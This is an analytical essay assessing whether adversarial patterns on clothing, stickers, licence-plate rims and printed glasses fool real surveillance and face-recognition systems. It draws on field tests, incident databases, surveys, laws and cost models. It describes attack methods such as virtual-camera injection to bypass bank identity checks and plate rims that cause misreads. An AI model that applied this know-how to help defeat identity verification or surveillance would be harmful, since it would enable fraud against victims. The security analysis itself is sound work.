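On 7 August 2026, during DEF CON, Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of his designs past a Flock camera in operation. According to the project, the camera recorded the car but generated no alert. TechSpot quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective." *Білл Свірінген винайшов візерунки для свого одягу, що роблять камери спостереження сліпими* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, also treats the drive as proof that the patterns can work in the real world.

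Unlike most laboratory experiments, the test used a commercial camera, the camera's own software and a moving target. But the absence of an alert counts as a success only if the same car would have triggered one without the pattern, under the same settings. None of the accounts mentions a comparison drive without the pattern. Assodigitale notes that the project has not published the camera's alert logs. These could show whether the software failed to detect the car, or detected it and found nothing to report.

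Even a well-documented success on a car would be weak evidence that patterned clothing works. A car's rigid panels don't crease, and the pattern covered far more area than a T-shirt can. Swearingen had also been able to study the Flock detector's internals.

### Road signs in production cars

A much more systematic test exists for road signs. Many new cars have a camera that reads signs and shows the speed limit on the dashboard. Earlier researchers, including Eykholt and colleagues with their stop sign, had mostly attacked models they had built or downloaded. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested existing academic attacks on the commercial systems in cars. They describe it as the first large-scale measurement of this kind.

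Some of these attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, which shows that a pattern from the academic literature can reliably defeat a product on sale. But the success did not generalize to other functions and systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than people expected from the earlier papers.

Wang, Xie and colleagues identify a likely major reason, a design they call spatial memorization. Once the system has recognized a sign, it stores the sign for that stretch of road, even if later frames no longer show it clearly. This keeps the speed limit on the driver's display when, for example, a lorry blocks the view for a second.

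Memory changes what an attacker has to do. To hide a sign, the patch must prevent recognition during the whole approach, because one recognition is enough for the system to store it. To make the car display a sign that isn't there, a false pattern may need to succeed only once. In a simplified model, if a hiding attack works in each frame with probability $q$, a false sign works in each frame with probability $p$, and the $n$ frames are independent, then

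$$P(\text{hidden throughout}) = q^n \qquad P(\text{false sign stored}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For an invented approach with 20 usable frames, the results are:

| Success in one frame | Real sign hidden for the whole approach | False sign stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 0% | 18% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 88% |
| 90% | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | Almost 100% |

An attack with a given success rate per frame can therefore be almost certain to fail at hiding a sign and almost certain to succeed at faking one. But neighbouring frames resemble each other, which makes hiding a sign easier than the table suggests and faking one harder. A system may also require several recognitions in a row before it stores anything, which has the same effect.

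The order of the frames matters too. If a patch fails while the car is between 40 and 30 metres away and then works all the way to the sign, its average over the approach may be high, but the car has already stored the sign. Eykholt and colleagues' figure of 84.8%, from frames filmed in a moving car, would be compatible with complete failure against a system that stores signs this way, if the remaining frames included one clear early view. Their stickers also had to both keep the system from storing the stop sign and make it store a speed limit instead.

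Wang, Xie and colleagues created new measures of success that account for the effect of memory, and used them to reassess existing attacks. Some of their findings contradict claims in the earlier papers. Their work gives a direct reason not to judge a product from frame-by-frame results on a model.

### From road signs to people

The reliable successes on cars are evidence that laboratory patterns can work on products, so Weckert's shirt, or something like it, might work at Kottbusser Tor. But given the failure to generalize, the shirt's success against YOLO isn't enough to assume that it would, and somebody would have to test it on that particular system.

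A car can keep a sign in memory for as long as the car is nearby, even if a patch causes long gaps in detection, because the sign doesn't move. A shirt that causes the same gaps could break a surveillance system's track of a pedestrian, because the pedestrian keeps moving and the tracker's prediction soon becomes useless without new detections. If the system reconnects tracks by comparing clothes, however, a bright green and pink shirt may make its wearer easier to find again.

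A watchlist alert is closer to the stored sign, because hiding a face in later frames doesn't withdraw the alert once the software has matched the face and alerted an officer. An impersonator at a door may need only one acceptance to get in, as with a faked road sign.

The success rates for road signs don't apply to clothing, because a sign is stiff and a car approaches it from a fairly predictable direction. At a site like Kottbusser Tor, several cameras may film the same person from different sides. If a shirt got its wearer past one camera on half of all crossings, and the cameras erred independently, it would get them past all of five cameras on only about 3% of crossings.

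Cars are also much easier to test. The dashboard immediately shows the experimenter which sign the system has recognized, and the experimenter can drive past again. The public cannot see what police cameras detect. Some security cameras for homes and shops notify their owner when they detect a person, so a tester could run a similar experiment on those without access to the software. The tester would walk past each camera 30 times in a shirt with the adversarial pattern, 30 times in a plain one and 30 times in one with a random pattern. If the plain and random-pattern shirts triggered a notification every time and the adversarial one never did, the adversarial shirt's true notification rate on that camera and route would probably be below 10%.

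## Records of real fraud and of people avoiding cameras

If criminals often used physical adversarial examples, some cases should appear in public collections of AI incidents. In November 2023, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six such collections for real attacks on AI systems (*What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*). Six incidents met all their criteria, and none involved a computed pattern that somebody printed, wore or projected.

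The two largest collections were AIAAIC, with about 1,400 cases, and the AI Incident Database, with about 650. The researchers filtered these with search terms such as "adversarial" and "hack", then checked the results by hand. They read every entry in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which had fewer than 50. They also went through the harmful cases on a world map of AI uses and searched two general cybersecurity collections, where they found nothing relevant.

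Only one of the six incidents, a tax fraud in China, involved face recognition. Another 27 only partly met the criteria, mostly because someone without bad intentions had demonstrated the attack, and eight had too little detail to classify. The biometric cases in this larger group involved flat photos, specially made masks and identical twins.

A search like this is unlikely to find dodging. Tuovinen and Halunen required demonstrable harm, and someone who avoids recognition by a shop camera because they dislike being recorded harms nobody. The AI Incident Database also collects cases of harm, and in face recognition the victim may be the person the camera recognizes. One case listed under *Facial recognition systems* concerns police in New Orleans who reportedly received live alerts from a private camera network despite a local ordinance.

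The search is almost three years old and did not cover court files, police records or official fraud statistics, where a fraud committed with printed glasses might appear only as identity theft.

### What "demonstrated" means in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the US, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In October 2025 it began to publish a maturity rating for each technique. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a filter for separating emerging threats from mature ones. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels: a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident.

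Adversarial patterns on stickers and T-shirts are classed as physical countermeasures. PromptRiskDB's *Physical Countermeasures*, a third-party copy of the catalogue's data, shows a rating of "demonstrated" and lists only one case, an exercise dated 2020 in which MITRE's own staff attacked a commercial face-identification service. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* breaks this exercise into ten steps. Some were ordinary hacking, such as finding valid accounts, so the pattern was only one part of the attack.

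ATLAS rates deepfake creation as "realized", and its entry mentions ProKYC, a tool built for account fraud. The category covers phishing as well as identity checks, so the rating alone doesn't show that criminals have beaten a face scanner.

The lower rating for physical countermeasures doesn't show that criminals have never used any of them, either. MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Countermeasures* also includes disguises and decoys in the category. If the wigs in NIST's driver's-licence case count as disguises, a criminal has already used one of these countermeasures, and the rating doesn't yet reflect that.

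### The Chinese tax fraud

AVID (2023) files the Chinese tax fraud under "Adversarial Example", but the accounts of the fraud describe an injection attack, and none mentions a computed pattern.

The fraudsters bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. According to the ATLAS record, as copied by PromptRiskDB, they then used a virtual camera app to present generated video to the face-recognition service that verified users of the tax system. The service accepted the video, which let them impersonate the victim and send invoices to supposed clients. AVID adds that two people ran the scheme through a shell company from 2018 and the service belonged to the Shanghai tax office.

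The South China Morning Post gives US$76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices, whereas AVID writes that the two people fraudulently collected $77 million, and Tuovinen and Halunen also describe that sum as money acquired. The newspaper's version is more plausible, because the amount on a false invoice is the value of a claimed sale, and a person who sells such invoices to help others evade tax would normally receive a fraction of it.

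The label in AVID matters more than the discrepancy of less than a million dollars, because anyone who counted AVID's entries for adversarial examples would include a large criminal success for a method that the criminals apparently never used. The matching network correctly matched pictures of the victim's face to the victim. The criminals got past the check that the victim was in front of the camera.

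### How an injection attack avoids the lens

When a bank's app checks a face, it asks the phone's operating system for pictures from the camera. On a phone that the attacker has modified, a virtual camera program can answer the request with frames from a video file. The frames arrive in the usual format, so the app may have no indication that they never passed through a lens. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes this as replacing the live feed at the software layer. (KYC, "know your customer", is the identity check that banks carry out on new clients.)

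This removes most of the difficulties that physical adversarial examples face. The attacker doesn't have to match ink or simulate creases and glare. Anti-spoofing software that looks for the edge of a sheet of paper won't find one. If the app asks the user to blink or turn their head, the attacker can do so on camera while face-swap software replaces their face with the victim's, then pass the altered video to the app.

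SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports a test by iProov, a company that sells biometric checks. In a test environment, its staff combined widely available face-swap tools with virtual camera software, got past liveness checks and completed an identity verification under a false name. ATLAS accepted the scenario as a case study, but it is a vendor's demonstration and doesn't show how often criminals succeed.

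Official evidence of actual crime is less specific. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, warned that banks had reported more suspected deepfakes since 2023, including some meant to get past identity checks. The reports record suspicions, and they don't distinguish video fed directly into the software, bypassing the camera, from a deepfake played on a screen in front of the camera.

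To stop injection, a maker has to protect the path from the sensor to the software, for instance by detecting modified phones. Training the matching network on adversarial patches would not help, because the injected video contains no patch.

The attacker needs control of the device. Someone opening a bank account from home already has it, and so doesn't need printed glasses like RealAI's. An intruder at an office door would have to open the terminal or reach its cable, perhaps in view of another camera. A thief with a locked phone would normally have to unlock it before installing a virtual camera, so the thief, like the intruder, still has to put something in front of the lens.

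### Photographs, masks and blended portraits

A photo is often enough to fool a face scanner. OECD's *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026) summarizes tests by the British consumer group Which?, in which a printed photo unlocked 64% of the Android phones tested since 2022. The OECD lists this in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but the entry reports product tests and no thefts.

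If the 19 Android phones that RealAI says it unlocked were as weak as those Which? tested, a plain photo would have opened about 12 of them. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups of phones come from different years and markets.

Face scanners at an airport and on payment tablets have failed similar tests. Fortune (2019) reported that a team from Kneron, an AI company, fooled a self-boarding terminal at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with a photo on a phone screen. The team also used masks to fool AliPay and WeChat payment tablets. Kneron sells face-recognition technology itself, and neither the airport nor the payment companies responded to Fortune's questions. As in the phone tests, nobody stole anything.

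A blended passport picture deceives the system earlier, when somebody applies for the passport. Software mixes portraits of two people until the result resembles both. If each person scores 0.55 against the blend and a border gate has a threshold of 0.40, the gate will accept either of them. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! obtained a genuine passport with a picture that combined one of its members with Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign-policy chief. The group did this as a protest and announced it, so it isn't a case of fraud, but a real passport office did accept the picture. Making such a blend requires no calculation against a recognition model, because the portrait works by looking like both people.

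### What zero reports can prove

An absence of recorded attacks with computed patterns has at least four possible explanations, which Tuovinen and Halunen give for AI attacks in general. The attacks may not happen, people may not report them, the reports may be outside the collections searched, or the reports may use words that the search misses. The researchers assume that all four contributed to their small number of results.

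A simple calculation shows how many attacks could be missing. Suppose that each attack has a probability $r$ of ending up as a report that names the method, independently of the others. The chance that $N$ attacks produce no such report is

$$P(\text{no reports}) = (1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.01$, the chance of no reports falls to 5% at about 298 attacks. With more attacks than that, the chance of at least one report would be above 95%. For small $r$, statisticians approximate this threshold as $3/r$, which gives 300 here.

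| Chance that one attack leads to a report | Most attacks compatible with no reports, at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

These are upper limits. Since no attacks have been reported, the true number could equally be zero, and even 300 attacks over ten years would make them very rare.

The difficult part is estimating $r$, which differs greatly between fraud and dodging. For a report to reach a collection, somebody has to notice the attack, identify the method and make it public, and then an editor has to include it. Take some invented figures for account fraud. Victims notice 90% of cases because money is missing, investigators identify the method in 20% of those, the bank publishes half of what they find, and half of what it publishes reaches a collection. Then

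$$r = 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.045$$

and no reports would be compatible with up to about 65 attacks. For dodging, suppose that staff notice only 1% of cases and everything else stays the same. Now $r$ is 0.0005, and the limit is about 6,000.

Successful dodging triggers no alarm, so other people won't notice it unless they have another reason to look at the recording. Even the wearer may not know that it worked.

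Fraud victims notice the loss, but not necessarily the method. A bank that keeps the picture from its face check could see a strange print around the eyes. If it keeps only the similarity score, it couldn't tell glasses printed with a computed pattern from a photo, a mask or injected video. If investigators can usually tell how fraudsters got in, the lack of recorded cases is fairly good evidence against widespread account fraud with computed patterns. It is almost no evidence about whether people use such patterns to avoid being recognized by cameras.

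The attacks may also not be independent. One gang could use the same pair of glasses 300 times, and either the police would uncover the whole series or nobody would uncover any of it. If nobody did, there would be no report, however many accounts the gang had opened. In the Chinese tax fraud, by contrast, one investigation exposed a scheme that had begun in 2018.

### Covering the face

Better evidence about dodging is that some protesters cover their faces in public and many governments already regulate this.

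In England and Wales, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets police officers order people to remove items worn mainly to conceal their identity. The power applies only where a senior officer has authorised it for a particular area and period. People wearing such items commit an offence only if they refuse the order. In 2025 the government introduced a bill that would create a broader offence of concealing one's identity at a protest in a police-designated area.

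Germany's federal assembly law is stricter. Section 17a bans people from attending open-air demonstrations in a get-up that is suited to preventing identification and, in the circumstances, intended to prevent it. Some states, including Berlin, have replaced the federal law with their own.

The German wording is broad enough that face paint in a computed pattern, such as the chevrons that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested, could count as a get-up just as a scarf does. Neither law would probably cover a patterned shirt, because it leaves the face bare.

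People have also covered their faces to avoid police face recognition outside protests. In 2019 the BBC filmed a man doing so as he passed a police trial of the technology in Romford, east London. Officers stopped and photographed him, and after an argument they fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. Covering his face may well have defeated the software, but the officers could see that he was hiding it. A conspicuous adversarial patch on the face would carry the same risk of drawing officers' attention.

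The patterned clothes already on sale are another form of avoidance. Cluley, a security writer, reports that Swearingen began his project because he wanted to attend a protest and felt uncomfortable about being tracked. Many of his Kickstarter backers probably want privacy too.

### Stickers and rims for licence plates

In the US, much of the resistance to surveillance cameras concerns licence-plate readers. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) cites an advocacy group's count of more than 130,000 such readers on American streets. A computed pattern is easier to use on a plate or a road sign than on clothing.

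In September 2025, Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* described a transparent license plate sticker designed by Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer. Depending on the pattern, an automatic plate reader either gets the wrong number or fails to find the plate, while people can still read it. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* names YOLOv8 and OpenALPR among the software he set out to confuse. The photo in Hackaday shows black specks scattered across the plate, although The Decoder calls the patterns invisible. Neither article gives a success rate or mentions a test on a camera in use.

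Even a sticker that always made a plate reader misread the number might not hide the car. According to Hackaday, plate readers also record a vehicle's make, model and bumper stickers, which can identify it when the number is wrong. A police officer who looks at the stored picture can also read the plate.

Jordan suggested that a patterned plate holder might work without covering the plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) built something similar in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*. They printed a pattern on an 8.4 by 16.8 inch poster and mounted it behind the plate, so that it showed as a border. The border makes the software draw a larger box around the plate, so the image passed to the text-reading stage includes part of the pattern.

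In the best conditions, the rim reduced the rate of correct readings by 60%. Software that correctly read 80 of 100 pictures without the rim would read 32 with it. A second rim, designed to make the software report a particular false number, succeeded in 18% of cases. The false number differed from the real one in only two characters.

The attack cost less than $100 and took less expertise than earlier attacks because commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the code. However, Kalidasu and Ganapathy had full access to the open-source reader they attacked, and they computed each rim for one car and one plate. They did not test the attack on a police camera.

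They put the pattern around the plate because Texas law bans stickers and coatings that interfere with the plate. They argue that a border that covers none of the text is legal there, and cite court decisions about ordinary plate frames. None of those courts had to consider a border computed to make a camera misread the number.

### Florida's law on hidden plates

The same rim could be illegal in Florida. *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (Florida House of Representatives, 2025) bans attaching any material "onto or around any license plate" that interferes with the ability to record its details. The words "or around" seem to cover the rim, and the ban applies even if people can still read the number. A driver who knowingly breaks it commits a second-degree misdemeanor, punishable by up to 60 days in jail. Before the act, this was a non-criminal traffic offence.

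The second provision, in Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025), created offences for a "license plate obscuring device", a term that includes manual, electronic or mechanical devices designed to interfere with recording the plate. Buying or possessing one is a second-degree misdemeanor, making or selling one is a first-degree misdemeanor, and using one to help commit a crime or avoid arrest for it is a felony.

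Carscoops argues that this definition covers Jordan's sticker, and reports no prosecution. A thin sticker may not count as a "device", and the ban on attaching material fits it better. That ban requires actual interference, so it might not cover a sticker that no camera misreads. A device that doesn't work could still be illegal, because the definition depends on what its designer intended.

The act was apparently not a response to Jordan. A legislator filed the bill on 27 January 2025 (LobbyTools, *Bill Summary*, 2025), and it became law in May (Florida Senate, *Offenses Involving Motor Vehicles*, 2025), four months before Hackaday's article. It came into force on 1 October, soon after the article, which may be why people connected the two. The act's definition of a device first lists mechanisms that flip or switch plates, so legislators probably had those in mind.

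Such laws have already influenced how designers use their patterns. Cluley notes that the noRecognition patterns cover a car's body but leave the plate clear, because obscuring a plate is illegal. He adds that it is unclear whether covering the bodywork could also become an offence.

Other opponents of the cameras attack the equipment directly. OPB reports vandalism of plate readers in at least 36 states, and describes a man who copied his method from somebody in Florida with a pool skimmer. A police intelligence bulletin quoted by 404 Media warns of "extensive and ongoing chatter" on social media about ways to interfere with Flock cameras, destroy them or cut their connections. It also mentions a traffic stop in June 2026 in which university police in Florida found a device that could locate the cameras. A driver with such a device can take another road instead of trying to fool the software.

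## Surveys of practitioners and the argument about what attackers would choose

Sceptics expect most attackers to choose something simpler than an adversarial example, such as taking another road to avoid a plate reader. They also point out that practitioners, the people who build and run AI systems, seldom treat adversarial examples as a priority. Two surveys published in 2024 give some idea of what practitioners think and how much access their systems give to outsiders.

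### Visible attacks and subtle ones

Cao and colleagues, who lit printed portraits with a coloured lamp, also asked people in industry which attacks worried them. They recruited respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each $20 for about half an hour.

Respondents saw examples of attacks, with descriptions and performance figures. Some of the attacks changed each pixel of an image only slightly, so that people would not notice. Others, including patches, watermarks, optical effects and the coloured lamp, had no such limit. Respondents mostly thought the attacks without this limit were more harmful in the real world (78%) and easier to carry out (98%). They considered the lamp, other colour changes and patches to be both the three most harmful attacks and the three most visible.

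When asked what makes an attack threatening, every respondent mentioned cheap equipment. More than 90% mentioned simple equipment and the ability to produce many adversarial examples quickly, and 70% mentioned how little knowledge the attacker needs. Patches scored fairly well on ease of use but far below the lamp. Cao and colleagues attribute this gap to the fine optimization each patch requires and the difficulty of choosing its size and position. Computed glasses and forehead stickers have the same drawbacks.

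The paper's text gives the number of respondents as 40, but its table of their ages and jobs adds up to 50. The percentages fit 50 better, since the paper reports a figure of 96%, which matches 48 out of 50 but no whole number out of 40. The table lists 39 algorithm or testing engineers, seven project or product managers and three general managers. Some respondents worked on face recognition, others on self-driving cars or healthcare.

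All the respondents said they were at least partly familiar with adversarial attacks, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that nobody answered at random. But people who want a task that pays $20 have a reason to claim expertise, and Raff and colleagues cite studies in which most practitioners knew nothing about the subject.

The comparison also favoured the lamp attack. Cao and colleagues summarized the answers by how little expertise an attack takes, how quickly someone can learn it, and how cheap and easy it is to carry out, and they had designed the lamp attack to do well on all three. None of these criteria measures whether an attack works on a product. The examples also didn't include an ordinary photo, a silicone mask or an injection attack. The survey therefore supports the view that subtlety matters little to industry staff, but it can't show whether they fear computed patterns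 more than the simpler methods that criminals already use.

Half of the respondents said customers had already reported problems. The main text describes these problems as involving visible attacks, while the appendix describes them as involving adversarial attacks. A complaint about a terminal that accepted a plain photo could fit the main text's description. The paper doesn't give the number of complaints or name the products, so the answers are a reason to ask manufacturers for their records rather than evidence that attackers use computed patterns.

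### What outsiders can reach

Grosse and colleagues asked mainly about facts that practitioners should know, such as whether an outsider can obtain their model or submit inputs to it. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI filled in at least part of the questionnaire. The researchers found them through social media, LinkedIn and online AI communities, and did not pay them. About half worked at companies with models already in use, in industries that included healthcare, cybersecurity and cars.

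Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% described a system that was open to black-box attacks. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that practitioners allowed with the number needed by 11 black-box attacks from an earlier review:

| Queries an outsider can make | Practitioners | Attacks that need this many |
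|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100–1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000–100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

They conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker. The table overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or none, which make up 24.1% of the practitioners' systems. The forehead patch GaP took about 10,000 queries, which would fit within the limits of at least 16.7% of the systems.

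The survey covers AI in general and has no separate results for face scanners or cameras, where access works differently. A camera maker could honestly answer that outsiders have no access to its model, although Swearingen reportedly extracted a model from a Flock camera. Grosse and colleagues warn that the answers cover only the routes practitioners know about, and that the real exposure may be greater. The survey could also overstate exposure, because a door terminal with no limit on attempts would count as allowing unlimited queries even though an attacker might have to print a new object for each one.

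The researchers put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, but that assumes a random sample. Their respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, and people who care about AI security may have been more willing to take part.

Respondents who knew more about AI security did not work on systems with noticeably tighter access. If security knowledge has little influence on access, the share of systems open to white-box attacks may be small because companies keep their models private for commercial reasons, rather than because they considered the threat and restricted access.

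The same doubt applies to an earlier result. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reports that almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in one survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. This may be the survey of 28 companies that Raff and colleagues cite, in which only six were ready to assign staff to making models robust. A company may be unprepared because it has never thought about the threat, or because it has looked into the threat and found others more urgent. Practitioners can reliably report their own priorities and the complaints they receive, but not attacks that nobody noticed.

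### The case for expecting simpler attacks

Sceptics argue that attackers usually want to get through a door or into a bank account, not to make a neural network give a wrong answer, and will choose the easiest method that works. For most such goals, there are simpler methods than a computed pattern. They therefore conclude that computed patterns will rarely be the main risk and that operators should deal with the simpler methods first.

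Gilmer and colleagues made much of this argument in 2018. They wrote that if an attacker can reach their goal without making the model err, research on adversarial examples may be missing something important about that system's security. One of their examples is people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and must evade software that recognizes the broadcast. The streamers crop the picture or film a television screen. Their viewers can see the change but don't mind it, so the streamers gain nothing by making it subtle.

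They apply similar reasoning to disguises. Many papers measure how much an altered picture differs from the original, but a guard who has never seen the attacker's undisguised face can't make that comparison. A rule that allows only small changes therefore leaves out some of the attacker's best options.

Apruzzese and colleagues used three cases from cybersecurity to study what attackers actually do. In the first, a security company gave them data from its deep-learning detector of phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades and no sign that anybody had computed a gradient.

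This is useful evidence, but the sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had computed a page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, it would not have been among the 9,000.

The second case is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as long series of queries, and may do so without machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not know what stopped a message, and a person trying to avoid a watchlist camera has a similar problem.

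The third case is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries is a poor way to measure an attacker's effort because it ignores the time spent. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning they reviewed from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of human labour.

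None of these cases involves a camera, and guesswork works unusually well in phishing because a criminal can cheaply put up a thousand slightly different pages and keep the ones that work. Someone standing at a door terminal has fewer chances, so a method that succeeds more often is more useful to them.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that detects network intrusions. It points out that an intruder has no access to the model and that these systems are not meant to answer outsiders' queries. This is less true of a phone that anyone can buy. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it adds no independent evidence on that point. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They write that real attackers may compute gradients but say they cannot yet prove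 it, and they call for forensic methods that could recognize an adversarial example after an attack.

### When a robust model is worth the cost

Even if computed patterns are rare, an operator might want to defend against them as a precaution. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies shouldn't do this by training a robust model, because such models usually make more errors on ordinary inputs. Training one can also add 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation needed to train a normal model.

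They work out how much accuracy a company could afford to lose. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $p$ the share of inputs that are adversarial attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training is free, the company breaks even when

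$$z = pA$$

With an accuracy of 95% and one attack in every 100 inputs, $z$ is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

For face scanners, the assumption of equal costs is unrealistic. When a scanner wrongly rejects its owner, the owner tries again, but when it accepts a thief, the owner may lose a lot of money. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation gives

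$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

Suppose one login in 10,000 is an attack with a computed pattern. If an attack costs the company the same as an ordinary error, switching to a robust model makes sense only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. If an attack costs 1,000 times as much, that limit rises to about 8.6 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that such a difference in costs can make a robust model worthwhile.

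The calculation still overstates how much robust models help, since adversarial training did almost nothing to stop dodging in Cohen and Sharif's tests. The term $p$ includes only attacks that a robust matcher could stop, so it excludes photos of the owner and injected video.

Nobody has published a good estimate of $p$ for face scanners. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a system's decisions by hand, which would at least give an upper limit. If staff checked 3,000 random logins and found no computed pattern, $p$ would probably be below 0.1%. The staff would need to see the pictures and know what such a pattern looks like.

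Raff and colleagues also prefer remedies outside the model. They suggest that the Chinese tax office could have required fingerprints, or had people register in person and receive a cryptographic key. Neither would be hard to understand or test, although both are less convenient than a face check at home.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* makes a narrower argument than its title implies. It considers black-box attacks that fool a model in use realistic, and white-box attacks impractical for most attackers. In its eight case studies, robust models seemed most useful where a company had already lost data or where customers could take the product apart. One example of the second kind was an antivirus program sold to home users, which anyone could study to learn how it recognized harmless files and then add the same features to malicious ones.

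Phones, door terminals and many security cameras are also on sale. Raff and colleagues also name banks and governments among the organisations at special risk, because a successful attack on a bank pays well and some governments face hostile states with large budgets. A bank that checks customers' faces could therefore accept their whole argument and still conclude that it is in the minority that needs a robust model.

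### What a successful attack costs

The choice between methods depends on the cost of a success, which can differ greatly from the price of an attempt. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the average cost per success is

$$\frac{c}{q}$$

A hypothetical attacker has two ways to fool a door terminal. Glasses with a computed pattern cost €500 per attempt and work half the time, so a success costs €1,000 on average. A printed photo costs €5 per attempt and works one time in twenty, so a success costs €100 on average. If the attacker can keep trying, photos are the better choice even though they fail more often.

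This assumes that failing costs nothing beyond the wasted print. If each failure costs a further amount $f$, because a guard may come or the terminal may raise an alarm, the average cost per success becomes

$$\frac{c+(1-q)f}{q}$$

An attacker fails on average 19 times per success with photos and once with the glasses. The glasses are therefore cheaper if a failure costs more than €50. At €200 per failure, a success costs €1,200 with the glasses and €3,900 with photos.

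This small change to the assumptions reverses the result. Sceptics are right that attackers compare the drawbacks of their options, but those drawbacks include the consequences of failure, which range from almost none at an unwatched side door to serious at an airport.

### Better checks, reuse and repeated attempts

The most serious reply to the sceptics is that their ranking will change as makers improve their defences. If better presentation attack detection cut the photo's success rate to one in 1,000, each success with a photo would cost €5,000, and the glasses would be cheaper even if failed attempts carried no penalty. Raff and colleagues accept this. They expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way in if companies improve only their ordinary security, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

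However, the same improvement could also stop the glasses. If it cut their success rate from one in two to one in twenty, a success would cost €10,000, and photos would still be cheaper. An attacker could also use another method, such as a silicone mask or injected video. Computed patterns become the first choice only when makers have defended against photos and these other methods but not against the patterns.

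Reusing a computed pattern can lower the cost per attempt. Suppose that €480 of the €500 pays for the computation and €20 for each print. An attacker who uses the pattern for 16 attempts pays €50 per attempt, or €100 per success, the same as with photos. Over 100 attempts, the average cost falls to about €50 per success. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a remark that the expensive part of a criminal operation is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks with no obvious features in common, not the optimization. A gang that had paid for such a tool could use it on many victims or sell it.

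Selling ready-made attacks helps dodging more than impersonation. A shirt or forehead patch can be designed to work for many wearers, and people already buy patterned clothes. Glasses that make one person pass as another are of little use to anyone else, and the attacker has to run the program again and print a new pair for each victim. Success at impersonation also varies so much between pairs of people that a tool might work well for one customer and never for another.

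Once a pattern is on sale, the defender can get it too. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender can respond after attackers settle on a method. If the method doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples of it and train a new model to handle them. The designer of a popular shirt would then need a new pattern, and customers would have to buy another shirt.

Some supporters of the research also argue that unattended terminals make computed patterns more dangerous, because attackers can try repeatedly. This is true, but repetition helps a photo more. A photo that works one time in twenty has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the device locks after five attempts, the photo's chance drops to 23%, while the glasses still have a 97% chance. A limit on attempts therefore makes the device safer overall but also makes computed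 glasses more attractive compared with photos.

But the attempts may not be independent. If a pair of glasses fails because its pattern doesn't work for that attacker and owner, showing the same glasses again won't help, and the attacker has to pay for another pattern. An attacker with several photos of the owner can vary the attempt more cheaply by switching photos.

### People who get only one chance

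Cost per success is a poor measure of how well a method dodges face recognition. A protester whom a watchlist camera recognizes on 19 crossings can't undo that by evading it once. They need a method that works the first time, and a medical mask or scarf is usually more likely to do that than a computed pattern.

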